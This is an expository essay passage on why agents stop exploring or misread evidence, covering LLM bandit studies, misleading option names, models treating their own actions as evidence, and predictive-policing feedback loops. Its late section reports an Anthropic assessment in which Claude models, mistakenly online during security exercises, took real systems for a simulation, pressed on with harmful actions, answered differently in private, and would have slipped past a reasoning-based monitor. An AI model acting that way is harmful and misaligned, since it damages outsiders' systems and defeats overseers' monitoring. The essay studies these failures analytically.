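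One version does show how the problem can arise. Chen and colleagues rewarded it for matching UCB's choices, and in its written reasoning it settled on a slightly different formula, with $\ln(N(a)+1)$ in place of $\ln t$. Suppose one option gave no reward on its only trial, while another gives 0.8 every time. With $C$ at 0.5, UCB returns to the first option after 39 steps. Under the model's formula, the first option's score stays at 0.42 and the other's never falls below 0.8, so the agent never tries the first option again. The formula therefore produces the hot stove effect, although the model made so many arithmetic errors that it didn't follow the formula exactly.

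*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also suggests that rewards for completing tasks encourage narrow behaviour. It let models explore text-based environments without a task, and the models found too few of the important places and objects. This result is compatible with the gains Schmied and colleagues report if training teaches a model to explore only as much as the training tasks reward.

### Names that settle the matter in advance

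The names of the options can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) asked models to choose repeatedly among three fields called "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". The fields always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to identify the best. The researchers then swapped the names of the best and worst fields. They scaled regret so that 0 means choosing the best field every time and 1 means choosing the worst every time.

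The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo had a regret of 0.01 with the helpful names. With the misleading ones, its regret was 0.97, because it kept choosing the grassland and almost never observed the desert's reward. Our robot's prior led it to choose Meadow over Salt, and OLMo's bias toward grassland presumably comes from its training text, in which grassland is usually the better place to farm.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, had a regret of 0.15 with either set of names, the same as UCB, so a language model can pass this test. But when Gemini had to recommend clothes to customers, a slightly harder task, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

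Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change which field is best, but the models generally explored much more once the rewards were negative. Warning the models about misleading names and telling them to explore also increased exploration. This usually helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were accurate, since a model with a good prior gains little by testing it.

Models also test one another poorly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model sends arithmetic questions to one of two others, which answer correctly with different probabilities. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all tended to pick one partner early and stay with it, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. When the partners were right 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the Qwen model settled on the worse one in half of its runs. An agent that tried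 each partner 25 times and then chose the one with the better record would pick the worse one only about 8 per cent of the time. Giving Qwen the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula reduced its failures to 23 per cent of runs, and giving it the calculated scores reduced them to zero.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how well those models explore.

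### Outputs mistaken for evidence

A language model's history contains text it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can mislead a model that learned to predict someone else's behaviour.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize, which is true of the recordings. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box with probability one half, as it should. But once "opens box 1" is in its history, the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half. It makes this mistake because the expert in the recordings opened box 1 only when the prize was there.

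Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observation that follows. A model that treats its own action as evidence calculates

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the expert would have taken this action if $\theta$ were true. It belongs there if the expert acted, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knows. The model's own choice reveals nothing of the kind. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, and leave the factor out:

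$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

They also tried both rules on a bandit task with five options. The best option gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best option with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model chooses option 3 and gets no reward. That result should divide by 3 the odds that option 3, rather than any given alternative, is the best. But under the incorrect rule, the model also treats its choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by 6, so overall they double. Five failures in a row with option 3 would raise the probability that it is the best from 20 to 89 per cent. Under the correct rule, the probability would fall to 0.1 per cent.

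In one published run, a model using the faulty rule chose a poor option 19 times out of 20 and received only five rewards. Two of the three runs with that rule settled on a wrong option. With the correct rule, which amounts to a form of Thompson sampling, the model was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three runs. Three runs with each rule illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

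The model learned to predict recordings of an expert, but the history here is no longer typical of those recordings because it includes the model's own output. The recordings also lack coverage, because they never show anyone opening the wrong box. Treating the model's output as if it came from the expert does little harm if the observations reveal everything the expert knew.

Ortega and colleagues suggest a way to train this error out of a model. During training the model chooses its own actions, and after each one an expert shows what he would have done in its place. The less probability the model gave to the expert's action, the larger its penalty. The expert has to be available during training, because recordings of him don't show what he would have done after the model's mistakes. Learning from recordings alone was still an open problem in 2021.

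*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the analysis to language models. When it is unclear who wrote a research paper, a model might guess "Maxwell" and then continue from text that names Maxwell as the author.

Schmied and colleagues report a similar result in their bandit tasks, although they weren't testing this theory. They filled the history with randomly chosen actions and repeated the last one up to 100 times. With many repetitions, the smallest Gemma2 model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest did so 14 per cent of the time. This behaviour could arise because a model treats the repeated action as an expert's choice, or merely because it copies frequent words.

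### Patrols that follow their own records

The same kind of loop can arise in much simpler programs. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that sends police where past records show crime. Officers record the crimes they find, the software uses those records to choose where to send the next patrol, and nobody patrols the places it doesn't choose.

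The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day somebody draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, somebody adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of the red district's share of crime.

If both districts have the same crime rate, this share should settle at one half. Instead it settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share is equally likely.

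If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10 and 11 per cent, the district with the higher rate eventually receives all the patrols. This takes a very long time when the rates are so close. The number of balls for that district has to grow about 100 billion times for the ratio between the two colours to change by a factor of ten. Until then, the starting records matter far more than the small difference in crime.

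Patrols concentrate in one district faster if the software that assigns them forgets old records, as some real programs do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of being removed after every round. According to estimates of drug use, one district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols and another the rest, but in the simulation the first district ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents report reduced the error but did not remove it.

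What fails here is the pollster's sense of "representative": the proportions in the records don't match those in the city. The software knows how often it sent officers to each district, however, so it can correct for this. After an officer finds a crime, somebody draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. Let $p$ be the share of red balls, and let $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_B$ be the crime rates of the red and black districts. The chances of adding a red and a black ball are then

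$$p\,\lambda_R\,(1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same in both districts, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. If 90 per cent of patrols go to the red district, the software discards 90 per cent of the crimes found there and 10 per cent of those found in the other district. Statisticians have long corrected surveys in a similar way, by giving less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

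With equal crime rates, the correction discards 82 per cent of all records in this example. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they overlook more crime in one district, the records will misrepresent that district no matter how well the software adjusts for patrols, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may then fail.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

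*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that misread accurate observations. It examines four cases in which Claude models acted on outsiders' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, concluded that the internet they could see was a simulation.

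Anthropic showed the results from a Mythos 5 session to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly judged only about 1 per cent that way, had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and had ignored the question for the remaining 27 per cent. For the research model, Anthropic made the same comparison using results from a period when the model was testing whether the internet was real. Separate copies judged 66 per cent of these to be signs of a real system, compared with 31 per cent in the session.

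These gaps don't prove bias by themselves, because the copies hadn't read the instructions. An agent with good reason to trust its instructions should start out nearly sure that it is in a simulation. But if it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each result is independently twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, ten results are enough to make the odds even. The Mythos 5 session contained nearly 1,900 actions.

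An agent can avoid that conclusion by supposing that the simulation copies the internet perfectly. No observation then changes the odds, as with Meadow and Salt. The research model decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. That explanation fits almost any observation, but its prior should have been very low, since hardly anyone would build such a replica for an exercise.

Other tests give better evidence that Mythos 5 wasn't simply weighing what it saw. Anthropic stopped the session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. Much later, with more evidence available, the figure was close to zero. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question came as a private note, against 13 per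 cent otherwise, although privacy has no bearing on whether a system is real.

The mistaken reading can't fully explain what the model did, either. In one test, Anthropic inserted stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replies mentioning that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing as planned. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to act this way because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

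The models treated their observations as staged, although nothing had filtered or altered them. Someone unaware of looking through a tinted lens makes the opposite error, taking altered observations to be accurate.

An outside observer can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning to detect reckless behaviour. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and classified the setting as a simulation. Anthropic found no single cause for the models' bias toward this mistake. The bias did not become more common during the reinforcement-learning runs Anthropic examined, and the company's newer models show less of it.

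### How these systems differ from AIXI

AIXI can also stop exploring and keep a false belief forever, but for different reasons. In Orseau's proof, AIXI stops because it has correctly learned that its explorations have been worth little. The largest Gemma2 model often calculated that it should try a new option and then chose a familiar one. AIXI can't do this, because it is defined to choose the action with the highest calculated value.

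AIXI does not mistake its own actions for an expert's, because it predicts only percepts. It also keeps its entire history and weighs every percept by the same rule. A language model has no explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and in long sessions software may replace the early history with a summary. After one such replacement, Mythos 5 went from almost never acknowledging possible real harm to doing so in about 40 per cent of its answers. The urn model of policing keeps only a count of balls and has no hypotheses or goals.

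OLMo's choice of fields most closely resembles the behavior of the agent that never tried action B. But that agent had weighed what it would lose by a trial against the later gains, and there is no evidence that OLMo did. One test would be to tell OLMo that the task will last a hundred times longer. OLMo would then have more reason to try the desert if it weighs losses against gains, but would keep choosing the grassland if it only follows the names.
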